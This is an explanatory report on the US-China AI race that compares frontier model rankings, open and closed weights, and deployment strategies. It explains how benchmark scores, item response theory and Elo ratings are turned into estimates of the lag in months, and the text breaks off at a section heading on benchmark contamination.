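# The US-China AI race: how the two countries compare in frontier models, industrial use and military use

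## What is being compared, and who the players are

The US-China AI race is the competition between the United States and China to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) and use it in industry and the armed forces. A country can be ahead in one of these areas and behind in another. Companies in both countries train and release AI models that outsiders can test. Mines, factories and offices in both countries install AI, and surveys and company reports give a partial picture of how many do. The two militaries also buy and use AI, but say little about it.

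### Frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. The date matters because models lose their place at the frontier quickly. Claude Fable 5, from the US company Anthropic, was at the frontier in June 2026. By the start of December, Amazon was letting anyone download a model that scored about as well, as Raschka showed in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

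Almost all frontier models are large language models. These are neural networks, long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training means finding good values for the weights. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer has the network predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in enormous amounts of text, and after every batch shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. Post-training then turns the result into a model people can use. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make better attempts more likely.

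A company can produce a new flagship model through post-training alone. The Chinese company Moonshot AI made Kimi K3.1 Pro by using much more computing capacity to post-train its earlier Kimi K3 on hundreds of kinds of task, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. The score on Moonshot's own test of long coding jobs rose from 55.95% to 61.2%.

Running a finished model also takes compute. The model writes one token at a time, and each token needs another pass through the network, so long answers take more compute than short ones. Some designs reduce the expense by using only part of the network on each pass. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash model has 552 billion weights, of which 8 billion are active when it reads and 16 billion when it writes (DeepSeek, 2026). Users can also pay for a model to do more reasoning before it answers. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent model-testing company,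 scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 35 on its lowest effort setting, for about $1 per task, and 58 on its highest, for about $10. Because the setting can change a score this much, a comparison of test scores that omits it is incomplete.

Developers release models in two main ways. The weights of a closed model stay on computers that the developer or its partners control, and customers use the model through an app or a programming interface. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. A factory or a ministry can run such a model on its own machines without sending data to anyone, and the developer cannot take back the copies. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) reserves the term "open source" for models released with their training data and code as well as their weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026)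 found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it covered came with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

Chinese models tend to be open and American ones closed, but there are exceptions among the top models. Alibaba's earlier Qwen flagships were open, but the company withheld the weights of its newest one, as Stan reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026). Amazon's flagship is open. A statistic about how far open models lag is therefore only a rough guide to how far Chinese models lag.

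### The developers

In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) lists the American players as three companies founded to build models (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) and the technology giants that took it up later (Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia). Gul judges that the frontier is largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. On 3 December 2026, the highest-scoring public model in Raschka's comparison was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's newest flagship is GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google's is Gemini 4 Argon, which Kavukcuoglu announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

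China has many more companies in the field. The best known abroad are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (also called Zhipu or Knowledge Atlas), but Gul calls these minor players beside Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei, which all maintain their own model families. Some entrants come from other industries. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026 after training it entirely on Chinese chips. Within weeks the model was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers buy access to many developers' models. Xiaomi, a consumer-goods maker, reached nearly a fifth of OpenRouter's volume within a year of launching its MiMo models. Gul sees this spread as a national strength, since one or two failures would not take China out of the race.

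| Developer | Country | Latest flagship, December 2026 | Released | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | Closed |
| OpenAI | US | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Closed |
| Google | US | Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | Closed |
| Amazon | US | Ergo | December 2026 | Open |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026, weights in November | Open |
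| Alibaba | China | Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | Closed |
| DeepSeek | China | V4.1-Flash-1017 | October 2026 | Open |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Open |

The table probably understates what DeepSeek can build. It lists the 17 October update of V4.1-Flash (DeepSeek, 2026), the smallest model of a new family. DeepSeek has retired its previous large model, V4-Pro, and sends that model's traffic to V4.1-Flash until a V4.1-Pro is ready.

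Estimates of the US lead over China have changed considerably. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, some experts put the United States three years or more ahead (Chow, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, 2026). DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 led people to speak of months instead, and cut the value of US technology shares by about $1 trillion. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic rich. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026 and matched or beat Claude Fable 5 on some tests (DW, *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground*, 2026), and people in Washington began to speak of a gap of weeks. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above the best models from OpenAI and Google on a widely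 read index (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). A gap of weeks was probably an underestimate, since estimates from late 2026 range from about three to nine months.

### Two strategies, and the word "race"

In the United States, private companies supply most of the money for AI, and the largest sums go toward the most capable models and the data centers that support them. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) cites an estimate that US firms spent $490 billion on AI in 2025. The federal government supports this effort through its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which prioritizes faster innovation, more energy and infrastructure, and secure supply chains. The government also restricts the export of advanced chips to China.

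China puts more weight on deployment. Its "AI Plus" policy aims to spread AI throughout the economy, and its latest five-year plan relies on AI to upgrade industry. The plan also calls for self-reliance in chips and progress in "embodied intelligence", meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world. Cheap open models suit this approach because any firm can adopt and adapt them. JPMorganChase describes the two countries' approaches as "different theories of how AI competition is won", with the United States expecting the best models to bring a lasting advantage and China expecting wide use to count for more.

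If that is right, "race" may be the wrong word, because a race needs a shared finish line. Gul comes close to this objection, suggesting that people waiting for a Chinese model to take first place may be watching for the wrong event. Chinese companies might instead take the lead in one specialty after another, as ByteDance has in video generation, while the country as a whole concentrates on practical uses.

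The case for calling it a race rests on artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that equals people at most intellectual work. Biden administration officials assumed that AGI was possible and that the consequences would be irreversible if China reached it first. If so, the race has a finishing line, and a lead of a few months could decide the outcome. Otherwise, such a lead matters only for what firms and armies can do with the better model before the other side catches up, and the rate of adoption matters more. Nobody has evidence that settles the question. According to JPMorganChase, US policy under President Trump no longer rests on any single assumption about it.

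The contrast in goals is also less sharp than it sounds. China's national AI plan of 2017 set out to make the country the world's primary center of AI innovation by 2030, and DeepSeek describes its purpose as building "world-leading general artificial intelligence". According to the technology analyst Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, some Chinese researchers favor robotics because they see it as a better route to general intelligence than bigger language models. So "race" describes the leading laboratories fairly well, the two governments less well, and mines and factories poorly, because a Chinese firm that installs a useful system there takes nothing away from an American firm that does the same.

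Wang used to think China was better placed in the long run because of its electricity, its researchers and its concerted push to spread AI through the economy. He now gives more weight to China's shortage of computing power, which is worsening relative to the United States, and to Chinese founders' fear of the state.

### Four things to fix before comparing

Answering "Who is ahead?" requires specifying the quantity to measure, such as a test score, the share of firms using AI or the number of driverless trucks, and the population of models, firms or military units to count. It also requires specifying the date or period the figures describe and the unit for expressing the difference, such as points, months, dollars or percentages.

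Raschka's figures show how much the answer depends on which models are counted. They use the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026, the United States led among all publicly available models, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 368 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 337. Among open-weight models only, China led, with Kimi at 337 and Amazon's Ergo at 323.

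Changes in the quantity being measured are harder to spot, because the measure often keeps its name. On 23 October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and two ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Four days later, Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of the index with a different mix of tests. Opus stayed at 58, Astra rose to 57 and Kimi fell to 46. The models were the same, but the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model had grown from 3 points to 12. Even on the new version, Kimi had the top score in one of the nine component tests, which covers practical jobs done through a computer's command line, so someone who cited only that test could report a Chinese lead.

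When a company announces a model before releasing it, a comparison can depend on the date it was made. When the new index appeared, Moonshot had promised Kimi's weights but not yet published them, and the best downloadable models scored 32. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the next day. The best downloadable score therefore rose to 46 in about a week, without any new training or testing.

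Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much per token as Claude Opus 5.5, according to Willison's comparison of list prices. For work that both models do well enough, a buyer may care more about that difference in price than about the difference in their scores.

### The evidence ladder

Test scores measure what a model can do, but not whether anyone uses it. For industry and the military, the harder problem is establishing that a system exists, that people use it and that it has an effect. This section therefore distinguishes five levels of proof: announced, bought, installed, in routine use, and shown to have an effect. The table applies them to two invented cases, a mine that wants driverless trucks and an army that wants software to find vehicles in drone video.

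| Level | Mine with driverless trucks | Army with video-search software |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | The company issues a press release about a "smart mine" | A general describes the project in a speech |
| Bought | The company signs a contract for 40 trucks | The defense ministry publishes the award of a contract |
| Installed | The trucks are on site and have passed acceptance tests | Named units have the software on their computers |
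| In routine use | The trucks haul most of the ore, shift after shift | Analysts use the software in their daily work |
| Shown to have an effect | Cost or injuries per tonne fall, compared with similar mines that kept their drivers | Analysts find more vehicles, or find them sooner, than colleagues without the software |

Evidence for one level is weak evidence for the next. A buyer can leave software unused, and a mine can run its driverless trucks only when visitors come. A model can also be famous and still be at a low level, as DeepSeek-R1 was if Cloutier and colleagues are right that nobody did valuable work with it. Usage figures such as OpenRouter's belong on the fourth level, though they cover only one marketplace's customers and leave out everyone who runs a model privately or buys it directly from the developer.

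There is less public evidence about how well AI systems work than about their launch, because companies have good reason to publicize a launch and much less to publish a disappointing result. JPMorganChase observes that neither government, nor the companies working under it, has much incentive to disclose progress or constraints, so the true position tends to stay hidden until some event exposes it. Secrecy about weapons and intelligence is deliberate. An outsider may find a speech and a contract but no later evidence, and so can't tell whether the system is in daily use or its buyers abandoned it.

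## Turning test scores into a lead in months

Outsiders test released models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Benchmarks produce percentages or ratings, but people arguing about the race usually want to know how many months ahead the United States is. To estimate this, analysts combine results from many benchmarks into one score per model, then use the release dates of earlier models to convert a difference in scores into a length of time. Both steps involve judgment, and for one Chinese model in July 2026, reasonable choices produced estimates of the US lead ranging from about five weeks to six months.

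### From many benchmarks to one score

The simplest way to combine benchmarks is a weighted average, which Artificial Analysis uses for its Intelligence Index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). The company sets the weights by hand, giving 15% to long office projects, for example, and 10% to Terminal-Bench 4.0, the command-line test on which Kimi K3.1 Pro came top. A heavier weight on Terminal-Bench would have brought Kimi closer to the leaders, and nothing in the data shows which weight is right. The tests are also mainly in English, so they would not measure the advantage in Chinese-language tasks that Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, claimed for Chinese models in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

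The tests behind an average also stop distinguishing between models as scores approach 100% and bunch together. Testers then replace them with harder tests, so scores from before and after the change can't be compared. This happened to the Intelligence Index in October 2026.

Item response theory gets around the ceiling, and largely does without hand-set weights. It came from educational testing, where examiners needed to compare students who had sat different papers. It estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together, on one scale. In its simplest form:

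probability of success = σ(ability − difficulty)

σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, the difference is 0 and the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. One extra unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, and two raise it to 88%.

An invented example shows how this links models that took different tests. Model A scores 73% on test X and 50% on test Y. The formula puts A one unit above X and level with Y, so Y is one unit harder than X. Model B has taken only test Y and scores 73%, which puts B one unit above Y and therefore one unit above A. The formula predicts that B would score 88% on test X.

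The research group Epoch AI builds its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) on this idea, using the approach of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It treats each benchmark as a single item with its own difficulty. Benchmarks also differ in how sharply they separate models, so the formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* includes a slope for each one:

expected score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

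Epoch illustrates the slope with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore useful for distinguishing between models with ECI scores near 145, but of little use for models far above or below that, which all score close to 100% or 0%.

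Epoch estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes at once, looking for the values that best reproduce the observed scores. It uses only those scores, not release dates, countries or computing power. It includes a model if at least four of the model's scores lie between 10% and 90%. For each model, it produces an average estimate and a 90% credible interval, a range that should contain the true value nine times in ten if the statistical model is right.

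These numbers have no natural zero or unit. If Epoch added 50 to every ability and every difficulty, all the predictions would stay the same. Epoch therefore sets the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and a ten-point difference should represent the same step anywhere on the scale. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, when the index launched, a five-point difference corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task a model could complete, measured by how long the task takes a person.

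Artificial Analysis now has an index of this type too. Its Progress Index, which Raschka used for the December 2026 comparison, is an item response theory estimate, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*. The better-known Intelligence Index is still a weighted average, so a lag computed on one index does not apply to the other.

Item response theory has its own problems. Every new result changes the whole fit, so a model's score can change even if the model stays the same. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in Epoch's data from around December 2025 and 146.5 in its data from May 2026. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that Epoch also replaced its fitting method in 2026 to get better-justified estimates of uncertainty. The new method can't handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch first changes them to 0.1% or 99.9%. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI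 is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) argues that the choice of cut-off affects the results. The formula suggests that this is because, on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, an expected score of 99% puts a model about 22 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.9% puts it about 33 points above.

The distances between models seem to be less reliable than their order. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a similar ability scale to adjust AI prices for quality, then rebuilt it without the benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data. The ranking of the models barely changed, with a match of 0.998 where 1 is perfect. But the spacing changed enough to shift the estimated fall in prices by 0.49 log points a year, compared with a main estimate of 0.73. This is a reason to convert scores into months using methods that depend on the order of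 models rather than the distances between them.

### Looking backward and looking forward

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026), distinguishes two meanings of "six months behind". The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, which can be worked out from past releases. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level, which has to be forecast. Most published figures are backward-looking.

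The time since the leader passed the follower's present level equals the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level only if both sides improve at the same steady rate. Suppose a follower is 8 ECI points behind a leader that has been gaining 16 points a year. The leader passed the follower's present level six months ago. The follower will need eight months to reach the leader's present level if it gains 12 points a year, or four months if it gains 24.

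A given gap in points also represents fewer months when the leader is improving faster. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. A follower's lag in months would therefore have fallen by almost half even if it stayed the same number of points behind.

Companies release models every few weeks or months, so a follower's score usually falls between the scores of two earlier leading models. Counting from the release of the higher-scoring one gives the minimum lag, since that model had already passed the follower's level. Counting from the release of the lower-scoring one gives the maximum. This range depends only on how the models rank, so stretching the scale would not change it as long as the ranking stayed the same.

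The alternative is to draw a trend line through each country's best models and measure the horizontal distance between the lines. scaling01 prefers this method because it treats both countries alike and shows whether the lag is growing or shrinking, but admits that a smooth line hides sudden changes. A Chinese model that departed sharply from the earlier trend would look like an ordinary point slightly above the line. Trend lines also depend on the spacing of the scores, which Zhu found fragile.

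The size of the lead also depends on the date at which you stop counting. On Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro reached a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the start of September 2026. The lag was 52 days when Moonshot opened access to Kimi on 23 October, and 64 days when it published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days, because Kimi was still the best open-weight model. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Kimi reached the level "within 93 days", but that figure is the lag in December, after Kimi's release. Since the lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model, an average over all days will usually be higher than an average over release days.

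### Why percentages mislead

News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. That figure comes from two ratings on Arena, a website where users type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The American model had 1,503 points and the Chinese model 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of the Chinese model's rating.

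Arena's points are on an Elo scale, a system devised for ranking chess players. The difference between two ratings predicts how often one side will beat the other:

expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

By the formula, a 39-point lead means users should prefer the American model's answer to the Chinese model's about 56% of the time, leaving ties aside. A 200-point lead would raise that to 76%. The formula gives the same S-shaped curve as item response theory, with the opponent's rating in place of the question's difficulty and about 174 Elo points to one unit on that theory's scale.

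The percentage means little because an Elo scale has no true zero. If Arena had started all its models 1,000 points higher, the ratings would be 2,503 and 2,464. Users would still prefer the American model 56% of the time, but the gap would be 1.6%. If Arena had started them 1,000 points lower, the gap would be 8.4%. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes the same problem with temperatures in Celsius, which can be meaningfully subtracted but not multiplied or divided. The ECI has no true zero either, so an ECI gap should not be reported as a percentage. Converting Arena's 39 points into months requires finding when an American model first reached 1,464.

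In October 2026, China Daily put the gap at around 3%, down from about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year, citing Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives the figure for June. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, gives the scores behind the 3% figure. They come from LiveBench, a set of questions and tasks marked for correctness. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4, a difference of 2.3 points.

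LiveBench has a true zero, so the gap between two scores can legitimately be expressed as a percentage. But it also has a maximum score, and near that maximum the percentage depends on whether one compares marks earned or marks lost. DeepSeek's model earned 3% fewer marks than Anthropic's and lost 14% more (18.9 against 16.6). Part of the gap's fall from 15% to 3% may reflect top scores approaching the maximum. The figure also compares only the best model from each country, and three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese.

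The result also depends heavily on LiveBench's choice of questions. In late October, Artificial Analysis named an updated version of the same DeepSeek model as one of the two best models then available to download. It scored 32 on the Intelligence Index, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. That gap is 45% when calculated the same way as the "3 percent" figure.

### One model, several lags

Kimi K3, which prompted talk of a gap of weeks, came out on 16 July 2026. In Moonshot's own table of 35 benchmarks, Kimi beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent (acting through software tools over many steps), and scaling01 found no serious mathematics or long-document tests in the table. scaling01 then worked out Kimi's lag on two broader scales.

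On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Kimi K3 scored below Fable 5, released 37 days earlier, and above Opus 4.8, released 49 days earlier. This puts the US lead between 1.2 and 1.6 months. Interpolating between the two models' scores gives about 1.5 months, while the trend lines give 2.9 months.

Epoch had not published an ECI score for Kimi K3, so scaling01 used the available results to compute a preliminary score of 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. That put Kimi K3 between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3-Codex from early February and GPT-5.4 Pro from early March. Based on those models' release dates, Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, while the trend lines give a gap of 6.1 months.

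Most of the difference probably comes from what the two indices contain. According to scaling01, agent tasks and short coding problems, which were Kimi's strengths, made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index at the time. The ECI results included FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which Kimi was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. The scoring also matters, because the ECI gives more weight to the benchmarks that best separate models of similar ability, while the other index uses weights chosen by Artificial Analysis. Raschka later measured Kimi K3 on the Progress Index, which applies an item response model to Artificial Analysis's tests, and got 95 days, or about three months, counting to the day Moonshot published the weights. That is between scaling01's two results.

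The range of 4.4 to 5.3 months reflects only the month between two OpenAI releases. It leaves out the uncertainty in Kimi's own score, so it isn't a margin of error. On Epoch AI's scores from May 2026, the bottom of Kimi's interval is about level with GPT-5.2 Pro from December 2025, and the top with GPT-5.5 from late April 2026. Including that uncertainty gives an ECI lag of roughly three to seven months. The calculation is rough because the scores come from two different fits, but the width of the range is probably about right.

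scaling01's forward-looking estimate is longer still. The target was Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected organizations on 7 April 2026. It had no official ECI score, so scaling01 converted Anthropic's own version of the index and arrived at 161. The Chinese trend line reaches 161 on 7 March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview came out, with a 90% band from 8.7 to 14.4 months. Extending the trends of single companies gives shorter lags of 8.6 months for Moonshot and 8.8 for Z.ai.

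This 11-month figure is compatible with a backward-looking lag of five months because the two measure different things. The target model scores 161, well above the 155.5 of the models Kimi K3 had matched. The 11 months also start in April, more than three months before Kimi K3 appeared. And the Chinese trend is slower than the American one. Moonshot had been gaining 13.8 ECI points a year and Z.ai 16.2, while Anthropic had been gaining 25, or 18.1 without Mythos Preview.

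On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01's projection has Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027, but on the ECI they never do. Neither extrapolation is very reliable, since they give opposite results for the same countries and much the same models.

Events since July suggest that the 11-month forecast may have been too long. Claude Fable 5 has an ECI of about 160, close to the estimate for Mythos Preview. By Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above Fable 5 on the Progress Index, and Moonshot released it six and a half months after Mythos Preview, sooner than the low end of scaling01's range. But Kimi K3 had looked better on the Progress Index than on the ECI, so the comparison doesn't refute the forecast.

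### The estimates as of December 2026

The longest record comes from Epoch AI, which found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and late 2025. For each day, Epoch took the best Chinese model available and found the last date on which the best American model was no better, treating scores within one ECI point as equal. The lag ranged from 4 to 14 months, peaking in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. When the data end, around December 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the lag was about eight months. Every model at the frontier throughout the period was American.

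Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, said in China Daily that China was two to three years behind the US before DeepSeek's breakthrough and two to three months behind after it. Both figures fall outside the range that Epoch measured. The first may refer partly to years before Epoch's data begin, but the ECI shows no gap as short as three months in 2025.

Raschka's estimate, the newest of the overall gap, puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the American frontier. It compares publicly available models, so it excludes anything either side has built but not released. Moonshot had published the weights 29 days before the estimate, so the lag at release was 64 days, compared with 95 for Kimi K3. Moonshot therefore gained about a month on the American frontier between the two releases.

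| Estimate by | Chinese model and date | Scale | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best model each day, 2023 to late 2025 | ECI | 7 on average, range 4 to 14 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 (trend lines: 2.9) |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Preliminary ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 (trend lines: 6.1) |
| Raschka | Kimi K3, when its weights came out | Progress Index | 3.1 |
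| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4 November 2026 | Progress Index | 2.1 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | Progress Index | 3.1 |

CAISI, the US government body that tests AI models, gave a longer estimate of about eight months for DeepSeek V4.

The ECI is not yet a good check on Raschka's result because Kimi K3.1 Pro seems to have no public ECI score. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), but its 14-point lead over Fable 5 may partly reflect a change Epoch made to its fitting method in the same year. If the difference between the two scales was the same for Kimi K3.1 Pro as for Kimi K3, its lag on the ECI would be four to five months instead of three, though this is a guess based on one earlier model. The evidence for a lag of "weeks" comes from one index that suited one model, and the best public Chinese models are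 probably three to five months behind the best public American ones.

### Open against closed is not China against the United States

Several widely quoted figures for China's lag measure something else. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* attributes its four-month figure to Mozilla, which compared open-weight models with closed ones regardless of country. Mozilla based its estimate of about 4.4 months on measurements by METR, which tests how long a task AI models can complete. At any given time, the best closed models could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open models could. Mozilla also found that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would reach the closed models' present level in only about three months, so the forward-looking lag is the shorter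 one here.

Epoch's estimate of how far open models trail closed ones is also four months for January to May 2026, with an average gap of 8 ECI points. For this estimate, Epoch refitted the index many times on resampled data and used a generous rule that counted an open model as level with an earlier leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of the refits. When Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

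Epoch put the lag of open models behind closed ones at three months for January 2023 to October 2025. On the same index, it put China's average lag behind the United States at seven months over nearly the same years. The two figures differ partly because of the matching rules and partly because some of the best open models in those years were American. Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind the closed frontier when it came out in 2024, according to Raschka. Because the three-month figure reflects American open models as well as Chinese ones, it doesn't measure China's lag.

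Using the open-versus-closed lag in place of China's lag is less misleading in December 2026, because the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese. China's lag on the Progress Index therefore can't be longer than Kimi's, though it could be shorter if a closed Chinese model such as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max scored higher. If the next version of Amazon's Ergo overtook Kimi, the open-versus-closed lag would shrink while China's stayed the same.

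## Checking whether the test scores can be trusted

DeepSeek's own test results for V4 Pro, its large model of spring 2026, suggested that it was about two months behind the best American models. CAISI tested the same model and put it about eight months behind. DeepSeek and CAISI used different tests, so their estimates could differ this much without either misreporting a score. To decide how far to trust such an estimate, a reader needs to know who chose the tests, whether the models could have seen the questions beforehand, how the testers ran the models, and which models were left out of the comparison.

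### DeepSeek V4 Pro on two sets of tests

CAISI's evaluation, published on 1 May 2026, used nine benchmarks in five fields. Two are held-out tests, meaning their questions are not public, so a developer cannot have trained a model on them. CAISI wrote one, PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a working program in a different programming language. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps the other, a set of abstract puzzles that it calls "semi-private" because a few outside parties may have seen them.

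| Benchmark | Field | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (held out) | Software | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (held out) | Abstract reasoning | 46% | no result | 63% | 79% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
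| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 92% | 94% | 99% |
| Overall ability, in points | | 800 | 749 | 999 | 1260 |

On six of the nine tests, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5, and it beat Opus 4.6 on four. On the other three, which DeepSeek's technical report did not feature, it trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 points. On the tests the report did feature, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. On CAISI's set of tests, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

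DeepSeek could not have reported a PortBench score because only CAISI has the questions, so the omission is no sign of bad faith. But developers do choose which results to show. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro with a chart of 14 tests that covered coding, science and knowledge work but had no cyber category. It also cited its own internal coding test. Outsiders cannot repeat either that test or PortBench.

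The weights also affect the result, as they do in the Artificial Analysis index. CAISI weighted the five fields equally, and the benchmarks equally within each field. Cyber and abstract reasoning have only one benchmark each in the table, and DeepSeek did badly on both. Together with PortBench, they make up half the total weight. If all nine benchmarks had counted equally, those three would have made up a third, and DeepSeek would probably have come out closer to the leaders. CAISI's rule is still reasonable, because counting every benchmark equally would give three similar mathematics tests, on which every model scores at least 90%, as much weight as cyber, abstract reasoning and PortBench combined.

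### What a 460-point gap means

CAISI combines the results into an overall score using the simplest form of item response theory. It treats each question as an item, whereas Epoch AI treats a whole benchmark as an item. CAISI reports the scores on the same Elo scale as Arena. On that scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model that solves a task 80% of the time has odds of 4.

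GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by 1260 − 800 = 460 points, which gives

ratio of the odds = 10^(460/400) ≈ 14

CAISI gives a margin of error of plus or minus 28 points for each score. If the two errors are independent, the gap is 460 points, plus or minus about 40, and the ratio is between 11 and 18.

On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, the formula predicts that GPT-5.5 will succeed 93% of the time. The predicted rate for GPT-5.5 is 61% on tasks that DeepSeek's model solves 10% of the time, and 99% on tasks that it solves 90% of the time. The factor of 14 therefore does not mean that GPT-5.5 solves 14 times as many tasks.

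The difference in average scores is smaller still, because benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. If DeepSeek's model solved 90% of the easy half of a benchmark and 1% of the hard half, its average would be about 46%. A model with 14 times the odds of solving each task would solve 99% of the easy half and 12% of the hard half, for an average of 56%. This is why the gaps on individual benchmarks in CAISI's table look smaller than the gap in the overall score. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, for example, the odds implied by the two models' average scores differ by a factor of about five.

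The factor of 14 also combines fields in which the two models were nearly level with fields in which they were far apart, so someone who wants a model for competition mathematics would learn little from it.

### Whether the models had seen the questions

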